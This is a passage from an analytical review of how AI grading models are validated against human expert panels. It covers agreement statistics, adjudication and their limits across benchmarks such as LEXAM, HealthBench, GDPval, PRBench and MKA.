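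Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, used the test to choose graders for a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Its 2,841 open questions come with reference answers, and two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, refined a grading prompt until they were satisfied with the results. The team then compared candidate graders with three legal experts on 50 items. Among single models, only proprietary ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, consistently did better than the human judges. Some combinations of open models did too, such as taking the lower of the scores from Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. The benchmark's final grader takes the lowest score from those two and GPT-4o, partly to stop a model from inflating the grades of answers from its own family.

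The test supports only the claim that a judge could replace one of the experts, although Fan and colleagues describe the successful judges as surpassing human judges. The statistical correction accounts for the number of experts but not the number of candidate judges, so when researchers try many models and combinations on 50 items, the best result is probably partly due to luck.

### Why the best possible judge is the majority

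Calderon and colleagues use the advantage probability to prove that a majority vote is the best-scoring judge. A judge that gives the whole panel's majority verdict has an advantage probability of 1 against every expert, so it never scores lower than any of them on any item.

The proof takes one item and one removed expert at a time. If the expert voted with the majority, the expert and the judge are tied because they gave the same verdict. If the expert dissented, the majority verdict had at least as many supporters as the expert's verdict, which loses one supporter when the expert is removed. The judge therefore matches more of the remaining experts than the removed expert does.

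For numerical ratings, the best judge gives the mean of all the ratings, because the mean has the smallest total squared distance from the full set. Removing one expert's rating doesn't change that expert's total, since their distance from their own rating is zero, and it can't increase the mean's total. The mean is therefore at least as close to the remaining ratings as the removed expert is.

Neither proof mentions the right answer. Suppose experts A and B wrongly accept a report, while C and the judge rightly reject it. With A removed, the judge matches C and A matches B, so they tie. The same happens with B removed. With C removed, neither C nor the judge matches anyone, which is another tie. Had the judge wrongly accepted the report, it would have matched both A and B and beaten C. The full set of possibilities for yes-or-no verdicts is:

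| Experts who are right | Judge that gives the right verdict | Judge that repeats the majority |
|---|---|---|
| All three | ties all three | ties all three |
| Two | beats one, ties two | beats one, ties two |
| One | ties all three | beats one, ties two |
| None | loses to all three | ties all three |

The two judges differ only in the bottom two rows, where the majority is wrong, and the judge that gives the right verdict always does worse in those rows. Although no real judge has access to the panel's votes in advance, a developer who trains or selects judges with this test will favour the ones that best predict the majority's verdicts, including its mistakes.

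The allowance reduces the penalty but does not make the test a better measure of accuracy. In the earlier example of a panel with a 10% blind spot, a perfect judge trailed each expert by 2.8 percentage points. It would pass comfortably at ε = 0.2, but with no allowance it should fail, and more items would make that failure more certain. A judge that shared the experts' blind spot and was right on 63% of the other items would trail by 19.4 points. With enough items, it would also pass at ε = 0.2, despite being right on only 57% of all items.

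Calderon and colleagues assume that correct answers are unavailable and that the experts' collective verdict is a reasonable approximation of them, so they do not present the test as a way to show that a judge is more accurate than people. For showing that AI outperforms people, they describe a separate version that sets ε to zero and scores everyone against correct answers from another source, such as an exam key. Unlike a comparison of averages, this version does not let one very weak person decide the result. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people.

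Another version is for projects with only one trusted expert. It treats that expert's verdicts as the correct answers and compares how closely the judge and the non-experts each match them.

### Swapping one label at a time

The alternative annotator test compares a judge with particular people, each of whom has to label a good number of items that others also label. Large projects often don't meet this requirement, because crowd workers leave after a few items and a specialist checking long documents may finish only a handful. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), co-written by all three creators of the original test, removed the requirement. Of the 20 datasets it used, 11 did not meet it.

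AltRA-Test measures how a group's agreement changes when an AI judge's label replaces a human one. It draws a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each item. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, replaces one randomly chosen label per item with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this hundreds of times, and the judge passes if, in at least 95% of the draws, alpha does not fall or falls by less than a set margin.

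The margin is 0.1 × (1 − alpha), where alpha is the agreement among the humans, so the judge may increase the group's disagreement by up to a tenth. If the humans' alpha is 0.6, their disagreement is 0.4 and alpha may fall to 0.56. The margin shrinks with larger groups because one label in ten affects alpha less than one in three. Unlike ε, the margin does not depend on what the annotators cost.

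Omar and colleagues chose 0.1 using simulations where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, judges less noisy than the simulated humans passed 98% of the time, and noisier judges about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the better judges still passed 88% of the time. When the researchers adjusted each test to allow the same rate of mistaken passes, up to 5%, AltRA-Test accepted more of the better judges than the alternative annotator test did. They suggest this is because AltRA-Test pools all the labels, whereas the older test divides them among separate comparisons.

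Most of these simulations assume independent errors, so the judge that agrees more is also more accurate. Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups of annotators who had different right answers for the same items. A judge that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it was less noisy than the humans. A judge that sided with a correct minority of experts would also rarely pass. The paper states that the test cannot detect errors that a judge shares with the annotators.

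On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models in 201 judge-dataset pairings. Judges passed in 71 pairings with the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before answering. They passed in 95, or 47%, when each judge used the best of up to five prompting methods. The 47% is somewhat generous, because a judge that narrowly fails gets several more chances to pass by luck.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every judge passed the test on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments or on ratings of loneliness. For loneliness, the humans had an alpha of 0.90, and even the best judge lowered it to 0.69. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best record, passing on 16 of 20 datasets.

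Some of the passes are very weak evidence that a judge can replace an expert. In the simulations, a judge that labelled items at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs when the humans' alpha was below 0.05, because the humans' labels were close to random too. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their own datasets fall below that threshold, including SOMOS, a collection of ratings of synthetic speech, where all seven audio judges passed but the human raters' alpha was only 0.05.

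One dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known answers. It consists of small photographs that people sorted into ten categories with 94% accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. All 36 less accurate combinations failed. This is good evidence that the test can separate better judges from worse ones when the panel is nearly always right. It is much weaker evidence about fuzzy tasks, where the majority may often be wrong and there are no known answers to check it against.

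Whether a judge passes can also depend on the test. Omar and colleagues compared AltRA-Test with the alternative annotator test, using ε = 0.1, on the nine datasets that suited both. The two tests gave the same result in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine of 11 judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the older test. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the older test. On SummEval, two passed AltRA-Test and six passed the older test. Omar and colleagues point out that without correct answers, nobody can tell which test is right in these cases.

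### Judges that raise the panel's agreement

Both tests accept a judge that is more consistent than the experts. An equivalence test can reject such a judge because it requires the judge to be indistinguishable from them. The Statistical Turing Test, as Omar and colleagues describe it, is an equivalence test. The judge replaces each expert in turn and passes only if the panel's agreement neither falls nor rises by more than a margin. The margin comes from the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people. A judge that makes fewer random errors than the experts will tend to raise the panel's agreement, and it fails if the rise exceeds the margin.

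When Omar and colleagues added an upper limit to AltRA-Test and changed nothing else, the pass rate of the better simulated judges fell from 98.4% to 3.0%. Such a limit makes sense in studies of disagreement itself, such as research on how different people perceive offensive language, because a judge more uniform than the people it replaces would misrepresent them. But someone who used the limit when looking for a more accurate judge would reject most of the good candidates.

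The judge raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. It may be, but a judge that repeated the majority's mistakes would also raise agreement.

Han and colleagues neither accept nor reject judges on this basis but put them into categories. They calculate

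z = (judge's average kappa with the humans − average kappa between humans) / (standard deviation of the kappas between humans).

A judge with z between −1 and 1 is "human-like", and one above 1 is "super-consistent". Of the 27 judges that passed both checks, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

The boundary between the categories is fragile. With three human annotators, there were only three kappas between humans, and their standard deviation measures how much the pairs differ, not statistical uncertainty. If Han and colleagues had drawn the line at 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1, six judges would have been super-consistent, and at 1.5 none would have been. The human baseline also changes slightly from judge to judge. As a result, GPT-4.5 was human-like with a kappa of 0.806, while a smaller model, Bagel-34B, was super-consistent with 0.804. The highest kappa among the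 four super-consistent judges was 0.813, only 0.012 above the overall human average of 0.801.

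## HealthBench: grading medical answers when physicians disagree

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. It consists of 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by models, and the model under test writes the next reply. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for the benchmark. Each criterion describes something a good reply should contain, such as advice to call an ambulance, or a fault it should avoid, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned.

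The automated judge, GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of "met" or "not met". *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the judge's instructions. Under these instructions, a reply must satisfy every part of a criterion, but it need not include every example listed after "such as". For a criterion that describes a fault, "met" means the reply has the fault.

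To check GPT-4.1 as a judge, OpenAI had physicians give the same kind of verdict on 34 general criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. It then compared each physician's verdict with that of another physician who judged the same reply on the same criterion, and compared GPT-4.1's verdict with each physician's. The comparison is fair because GPT-4.1 and the physicians are both measured against one physician at a time.

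As a judge, GPT-4.1 had a macro-F1 of 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, give a range of 0.57 to 0.73 for physicians compared with each other, depending on which of seven themes the conversation falls under. By this measure, the judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. This result, like those of the later medical benchmarks, is for an automated judge, not for physicians assisted by AI.

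Newer models do not obviously do better, even after more than a year of progress. Hisada and colleagues ran more recent graders on 52 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had given 852 verdicts. The graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other, though the sample is small.

### Where the disagreement comes from

OpenAI attributed the physicians' disagreement to many causes, from ambiguous criteria to different attitudes to risk. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure these causes using 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply judged on one criterion. The median number of physicians per case was two, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The disagreement rate ranged from 19.2% for conversations that test whether a model hedges appropriately to 30.0% for those that test whether it asks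 for information it needs.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variation in the verdicts into three parts. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, so little of the variation comes from some graders being stricter than others. Removing the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Neither the criterion nor the physician explains the remaining 81.8%.

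The 81.8% residual includes differences between replies as well as disagreement between physicians, because the statistical model has no term for the case. For example, two physicians may agree that one reply tells the user to call an ambulance and another does not, and that difference still adds to the residual. We can use the disagreement rate to roughly separate the two sources. If two yes-or-no verdicts on the same case differ with probability d, the variance within cases is d/2, which is 0.1125 here, out of a total variance of 0.181.

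| Source of variation in the verdicts | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 16% |
| Physician's general leniency | 2% |
| Differences between replies that the physicians agree on | 22% |
| Other disagreement about the same case | 60% |

The last row still combines firm disagreement between physicians with inconsistency in each physician's own verdicts. The data cannot separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. Suppose that all physicians agree on 55% of cases, and that on the other 45%, half of them firmly believe the reply meets the criterion and half firmly believe it does not. Two physicians chosen at random will then disagree on 22.5% of all cases. The rate would be the same if nobody had a firm view on those 45% and every physician in effect flipped a coin. Only a second grading of the same cases would distinguish these situations. Physicians with firm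 views would repeat every verdict, while physicians who were in effect flipping coins would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

The difference matters for improving the reference, because careless or wavering verdicts might become more consistent if physicians took more time, but firm differences of view would remain until someone decided which view was right. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the residual. They base this on a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a difficult category, the second diagnosis matched the first only 53% of the time. Reading a biopsy is a different task from marking a chatbot's reply, so their estimate is little more than a guess.

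Other attempts to explain the disagreement mostly failed. Disagreement varied little across the 34 criteria, which explained 15.8% of the variation in verdicts but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how much physicians disagreed. Predictions based on a language model's representation of the text's meaning were no better than chance.

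### Missing context and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern concerned information the user had left out. For 8,526 cases, physicians had separately classified the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
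| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, possibly because the physicians were judging a reply and not a patient. If the evidence for a treatment is inconclusive, two physicians can easily agree that a reply should mention this, and that it did. But if a user hasn't given their age or said how long they have had a fever, each physician has to imagine the missing facts before deciding whether the reply was adequate.

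Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling such gaps would be the most promising way to reduce disagreement. Their data do not test this directly, because the three groups contain different conversations and physicians may have applied different criteria to them. The analysis does not appear to adjust for this. The classification also explains only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Filling every gap would also make it harder to test whether a model asks for missing information, which is one of the things HealthBench measures.

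### How much disagreement limits the score

Borgohain and Mariathas also argue that physicians' disagreement on 22.5% of cases caps the score any grader can achieve, and that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 therefore does not really reflect a limitation of the model.

If we assume exactly two physicians per case, which is true of 94.1% of cases, we can calculate the highest agreement a judge could reach. A judge can match both physicians when they agree but only one when they disagree, so the maximum is 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or 88.75%.

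The cap on macro-F1 also depends on how often physicians gave each verdict. They said "met" 77% of the time, so both must have said "met" on about 66% of cases and "not met" on about 12%. A judge would get the highest macro-F1 by matching all of these shared verdicts and saying "not met" on every disputed case, because "not met" is rarer and each match on it counts for more. That judge would score 0.86 if the calculation pools all the verdicts. By the same figures, one physician scores about 0.68 against another.

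| Compared with one physician | Agreement | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another physician | 77.5% | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | | 0.709 |
| Judge that is always right, if physicians' errors are independent | 87% | 0.78 |
| Highest score possible for any judge | 88.75% | 0.86 |

Disagreement among physicians explains why no judge can score 1, but not why GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. That score is slightly above the level of another physician and well below the maximum that disagreement allows. Borgohain and Mariathas seem to have made the familiar mistake of treating the physicians' own level of agreement as that maximum.

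The third row of the table requires stronger assumptions than the fourth. If physicians are equally accurate, make independent errors and are as likely to err in one direction as the other, a disagreement rate of 22.5% means that each is right about 87% of the time. A judge that is always right would therefore agree with each physician about 87% of the time. This is below the cap because the judge disagrees with both physicians when both are wrong.

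It follows, without assuming independence, that a perfect judge's agreement with one physician is 88.75% minus the share of cases on which both physicians are wrong. If that share is above 11.25%, the perfect judge agrees with physicians less often than they agree with each other. The HealthBench data doesn't show how large the share is.

Much of the cap comes from using one other physician as the reference, since every mistake by that physician counts against the judge. If the reference were instead the majority of three equally accurate physicians with independent errors, a perfect judge would agree with it about 95% of the time, up from 87%. This isn't possible for most HealthBench cases, because they have only two physicians, and there is no majority when the two disagree.

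*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about a benchmark of cases from online medical forums. Two physicians judged replies on 292 criteria and agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.89, which the paper calls the "theoretical upper bound". If the two possible verdicts were about equally common, the real bound would be close to 0.945. The difference hardly matters here, because the paper's grader, also GPT-4.1, reached only 0.76 and was clearly worse than a physician.

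### What adjudication changes

The obvious remedy for a noisy reference is to have someone settle the disagreements, as Hisada and colleagues did for JHealthBench-L, which adapts 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medicine. Two physicians independently judged one reply to each consultation. A group that included physicians then reviewed the verdicts they disagreed on, along with any criteria whose wording had changed. This produced 997 adjudicated verdicts from 77 consultations.

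The two physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.756 with each other. Nine versions of automated graders scored between 0.795 and 0.851 against the adjudicated verdicts, so all of them appeared to beat the physicians. The best was a fairly small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 5.5 almost level at 0.850. But the physicians were scored against each other, and Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that adjudication had removed some of the individual variation from the verdicts used to score the graders.

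The physicians' own scores against the adjudicated verdicts were 0.858 and 0.898, both higher than the best grader's. This comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because their verdicts helped create the reference. When they agreed, their shared verdict normally became the adjudicated one. When they disagreed, the adjudicated verdict matched one of them. They agreed on 75.6% of the criteria that both had seen in the same wording, so their average agreement with the adjudicated verdicts should be 75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%, which is 87.8%. The average of 0.858 and 0.898 is also 0.878. (Percent agreement and macro-F1 nearly coincide here because "met" and "not met" were almost equally common.) The two scores would have had this average even if the adjudicators had settled disagreements at random. The scores show only that the adjudicators sided with the second physician somewhat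 more often than the first.

A fair comparison would need a third physician whose verdicts played no part in the adjudication. One can estimate how such a physician would do, assuming the same accuracy as the other two and independent errors:

- If the adjudicators always picked the right side, the third physician would match the adjudicated verdicts about 84% of the time.
- If they picked sides at random, the figure would be 75.6%, the same as between any two physicians.

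The real adjudicators presumably fell in between. The best graders, at about 85%, therefore look at least as good as another physician. The weakest, GPT-6.1-Sol at 79.5%, could be better or worse than one.

Adjudication cannot remove every error. The group did not normally revisit verdicts on which the two physicians agreed, so their shared errors stayed in the reference, and a grader that judged those cases correctly lost points. The physicians also revised the criteria in the same session as they judged the replies, and Hisada and colleagues warn that the physicians were not an independent panel.

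Hisada and colleagues' graders trailed the physicians by more than five points on HealthBench's own verdicts, where the reference was one physician at a time, but led them by four to ten points on the adjudicated Japanese set. The language, criteria and replies changed along with the reference, so we can't tell how much of the reversal is due to adjudication, but either result alone would make the question look more settled than it is.

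### Two separate groups of physicians

ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark of Chinese medical cases, had two separate groups of physicians mark the same replies, but it has no adjudicated verdicts. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. Both groups judged replies from 11 models to 250 cases on 30 criteria per case, giving 82,500 pairs of verdicts.

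The two groups' macro-F1 with each other averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 for replies by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for those by DeepSeek V3.2. Agreement was often low on replies that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as when a patient should seek emergency care. Some physicians gave credit for what a reply implied, while others required it to be stated.

Zheng and colleagues compared three automated judges with each group separately, so the judges faced the same kind of reference as the physicians did.

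| Judge | Macro-F1 with group 1 | Macro-F1 with group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' verdicts | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

GPT-5.1 is a far more capable model than Qwen3-8B, yet it agreed with the physicians slightly less. It was also much stricter, judging that replies met 36.9% of the criteria, compared with 51.0% for the first group of physicians and 54.3% for the second. The gap with the second group alone means that GPT-5.1 and those physicians disagreed on at least 17.4% of verdicts. Without adjudicated verdicts, we can't tell whether GPT-5.1 wrongly withheld credit or the physicians were too generous.

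The trained judge has the opposite advantage. Its average of 0.826 is about five points higher than the physicians' agreement with each other. Zheng and colleagues sensibly tested it only on replies from models absent from its training data. But the training replies apparently came from the same 250 cases, so the judge could learn how these physicians tended to read each criterion. That is useful for predicting their judgments, but it would raise the judge's score just as much when the physicians had misread a criterion as when they had read it correctly.

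### Accepting a grader at the lower quartile

Zhao and colleagues checked their grader on the part of their benchmark that uses patients' laboratory reports. Physicians had divided the expected content of each reply into small criteria that others could judge one at a time. Each criterion that makes a medical claim is linked to a supporting passage in a guideline or textbook. In the leave-one-expert-out comparison, the three physicians matched their reference on an average of about 92% of verdicts. If their errors were independent, two individual physicians would agree on roughly 88% of verdicts, compared with 77.5% in HealthBench.

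This is some evidence against Borgohain and Mariathas's other conclusion, that better criteria alone would not raise the ceiling. They compared 34 existing criteria, most of which call for a value judgment, and found that which one a physician applied made little difference. That comparison cannot show what would happen with criteria of a different kind. However, Zhao and colleagues' tasks differ from HealthBench's in many other ways, and all the replies in their check came from a single model, so the criteria may be only part of the explanation.

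Zhao and colleagues also had a rule for accepting the grader. Its macro-F1 had to be at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or its 95% confidence interval had to include the physicians' average. The three physicians scored 0.883, 0.913 and 0.918, which puts the lower quartile at about 0.898. The grader passed with 0.930, although it was scored against a slightly different reference than the physicians were.

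The rule is lenient. A grader could pass the first condition while being worse than two of the three physicians. The second condition becomes easier to meet as the study gets smaller, because the grader's interval widens. The interval extended about 0.015 in each direction. With a quarter as many items, it would have been about twice as wide, and a grader that scored 0.875 could have passed despite being worse than all three physicians. In the alternative annotator test, by contrast, a smaller sample makes it harder for a judge to pass.

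The grader was also weaker at detecting critical errors, such as a misused threshold or an altered test result, than its overall score suggests. It scored 0.906 on these errors, while the physicians scored 0.906, 0.915 and 0.969. Zhao and colleagues applied their rule only to the overall result. On critical errors alone, the grader would have fallen just short of the lower quartile, about 0.911. It would still have passed on the second condition, because these errors were so rare that its confidence interval was wide, from 0.825 to 0.970.

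## GDPval and other professional work judged by comparison

In HealthBench, physicians judge whether a reply meets one criterion at a time, whereas experts in GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, give a single verdict on a whole piece of work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks for *GDPval* from professionals in 44 occupations and made 220 of them public. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's deliverable, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. To grade a model, experts in the same occupation ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables for the same request. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader.

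The grader is based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files and two deliverables and picks the better one. To measure its agreement with the experts, Patwardhan and colleagues give each verdict a number: 1 if the model's deliverable is better, 0 if the human's is better, and 0.5 for a tie. If H is an expert's verdict and A is the grader's, their agreement is

1 − |H − A|.

Matching verdicts score 1, opposite preferences score 0, and a tie against a preference scores 0.5. The same formula measures agreement between two experts who graded the same deliverable. Average agreement across deliverables was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts. These figures exclude 12 public tasks that the grader could not handle reliably, for example because they required internet access.

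The comparison is fair because the grader and the experts are both measured against single experts. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5% below the experts.

### What the five-point gap leaves out

If we assume for now that every comparison has a right answer, that nobody declares a tie, and that the experts are equally accurate and make independent errors, we can use the formula for two-way verdicts to estimate accuracy from agreement. The experts' 70.8% agreement with each other means that each is right about 82% of the time, and the grader's 65.7% agreement with them means that it is right about 74% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each expert about 82% of the time, which is about 16.5 points more than the grader does. That is more than three times the published gap of 5.1 points between the grader and the experts. A coin flip would agree with the experts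 50% of the time, so OpenAI's grader is about halfway between guessing and perfection.

How much ties change this depends on why experts declare them. Some experts may call a tie because they cannot tell which deliverable is better. If a fifth of all verdicts were ties of this kind, a perfect judge would still score about 81%. But some deliverables may really be equally good. If this is true of a fifth of the comparisons, and experts choose at random between equally good deliverables, a perfect judge would declare a tie and score 0.5 each time, which is also what two experts would average. Its overall score would fall to about 79%, 13 points above the grader's.

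Shared errors matter more. The next table keeps the experts' agreement at 70.8% but assumes that on some comparisons they are all wrong.

| Comparisons on which all experts are wrong | Perfect judge's agreement with an expert | Distance above the grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 16.5 points |
| 5% | 77.0% | 11.3 points |
| 10% | 71.7% | 6.0 points |
| 15% | 66.3% | 0.6 points |

In the last row, a perfect judge's agreement score would be almost the same as the present grader's, so the score could not distinguish between them.

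GDPval's experts may well share some errors. The deliverables had no labels, but their style could reveal their source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. If experts recognise AI work and share a prejudice for or against it, they will agree for reasons unrelated to quality.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's deliverable, which is about what the agreement figure predicts. Experts disagree on 29% of comparisons. In about half of those, or 15% of all comparisons, the first expert will prefer the human's work and the second the model's. GPT-5 failed to win about 61% of its comparisons, so a second expert should prefer its work in roughly a quarter of those. The new ratings therefore confirm how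 often experts disagree, but they cannot show how often both experts were wrong.

Judges' reasons can help show whether a disagreement is a mistake. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between pairs of AI answers in their fields. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and with a GPT-4 judge 64% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 72% and 60%. The GPT-4 judge often overlooked inaccurate or harmful advice that the experts had flagged, and it tended to treat longer answers as clearer. Overlooking such advice is an error of fact, but treating longer answers as clearer could partly reflect a difference in taste.

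### Newer graders for the same tasks

A later conference version of the GDPval paper repeats the 66% and 71% figures and adds that the grader also receives a rubric. The grader agreed with experts less than average on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. Experts also agreed less with each other about work by capable models, which was harder to distinguish from a professional's. Current models are much stronger than those in the study, so experts probably agree about their work less than 71% of the time.

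Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now rates models on the same tasks, also through blind comparisons. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a rotating panel of three AI judges replaced a single judge in June 2026, and the scale puts human experts' work at about 1000. A panel cancels out some of each judge's quirks, but if the judges' errors are as correlated as those that Hossain and colleagues measured, it provides only about as much information as two independent judges. If a model scores above 1000, the AI judges rated its work above that of human experts, but experts might not agree.

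### A judge that agrees with experts more than they agree with each other

In *The Alien Space of Science*, the automated judge, GPT-5.5, had a higher agreement rate than the experts, 68% compared with 58%. The experts were fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each compared one pair of AI-written research reports, with five experts judging each of the ten pairs.

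The calculation used for GDPval implies that these experts were right 70% of the time and the judge 95%. A perfect judge would agree with an expert only 70% of the time, two points more than this judge did. But the 95% interval for the judge's agreement runs from 54% to 80%. The low end corresponds to an accuracy of 60%, which is worse than an expert's, and the high end to an accuracy above 100%, which is impossible.

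With so few pairs, it is possible to work out how the votes must have fallen. If the judge gave one verdict per pair, the published figures, including its match with the majority on eight pairs, fit only two patterns:

- The experts were unanimous on one pair, split four to one on six, and split three to two on three.
- The experts were unanimous on three pairs and split three to two on seven.

In both patterns, the judge agreed with the experts wherever they were unanimous. If it had disagreed with them on one of those pairs, its agreement would have fallen from 68% to 58%, and its lead would have disappeared.

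An ordinary sixth expert could also have got this result by luck. If each of the six votes on a pair were equally likely to be the judge's, a lead of at least ten points would occur about 30% of the time under the first pattern and 13% under the second. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 5% before they claim a difference.

The next table shows the estimated number of pairs a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at that standard, if experts are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent.

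| Judge's real lead in agreement | Judge's accuracy | Pairs needed with two experts each | Pairs needed with five experts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 95% | about 160 | about 30 |
| 5 points | 82.5% | about 820 | about 210 |

Five experts per pair are more efficient because they provide ten expert-to-expert comparisons instead of one. The first row is optimistic because even a perfect judge would lead these experts by only 12 points. For a five-point lead, the study would need more than 1,000 expert judgments, each taking over an hour at GDPval's pace.

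Even then, the lead could come from errors that the judge shares with the experts, such as a liking for polished writing.

### Near ties in finance and law

Larger studies often end in a near tie. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) published 1,100 questions about finance and law, with 19,356 marking criteria written by professionals. To choose an automated judge, they had two experts and several models decide whether answers to 101 of the questions met each criterion.

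| Judge | Average kappa with an expert | Average macro-F1 with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1. Akyürek and colleagues considered them on par with an expert and chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

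However, the experts' macro-F1 and kappa are inconsistent. When two raters give yes-or-no verdicts on the same items, kappa cannot be lower than twice the macro-F1 minus one. A macro-F1 of 0.813 therefore requires a kappa of at least 0.626, but the experts' kappa is given as 0.589. One figure may be a misprint, or the two may come from different calculations. The experts were ahead of every judge on both measures if the macro-F1 is right, but behind GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on both if the kappa is right.

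The differences are small either way, so "on par" is a fair description, but the judges may still have considerable room to improve. If "met" and "not met" are about equally common and the experts' errors are independent, a perfect judge's kappa with an expert is the square root of the kappa between experts. That would be about 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the best judges here.

*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations that test conflict resolution and project management. Human experts had kappas of 0.45 to 0.64 with each other, even after several rounds of training to align their ratings, and the automated rater agreed with them about as well. The researchers then used only automated raters for the rest of their analysis. This saves a lot of expert time, but the automated rater matched only a moderate level of agreement.

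### When experts almost never disagree

MKA, a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026, is at the other extreme. Its 200 tasks require AI agents to combine information from files such as blueprints, radiographs and charts, usually to produce a document or spreadsheet. Each task has an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, had three experts mark one deliverable from each of 50 tasks, and they used GDPval's formula to measure agreement. The experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of criteria, and an automated grader based on GPT-6 Luna agreed with them on 96.2%. (Both figures give more weight to the more important criteria.)

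If the experts' errors are independent, each expert is right about 99.9% of the time, and a perfect judge would also score about 99.9%. That is a tenth of a point above the experts' agreement with each other, a difference far too small for any realistic study to detect. If the experts made the same error on more than about one criterion in a thousand, a perfect judge would score below the experts' agreement with each other.

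The grader, though, is 3.6 points below the experts and 3.7 below a perfect judge, so the published gap is close to the real one. It is wrong on about 3.7% of criteria and an expert on about 0.1%, so it makes dozens of times as many mistakes. Singh and colleagues describe it as matching 96.4% of the agreement between humans, which makes it sound much closer to an expert than it is. By the same calculation, GDPval's grader makes less than one and a half times as many mistakes as an expert, despite its much lower agreement score.

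Most of the MKA grader's mistakes come from being too lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that the majority of experts had failed, for example by giving credit for a correct figure when the deliverable's final figure was different. It failed 2.1% of those that the majority had passed. Since passes are more common than fails, the two kinds of error partly cancel out in a task's total score, and the grader's totals correlated at 0.97 with the experts'.

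### Why narrow criteria raise agreement

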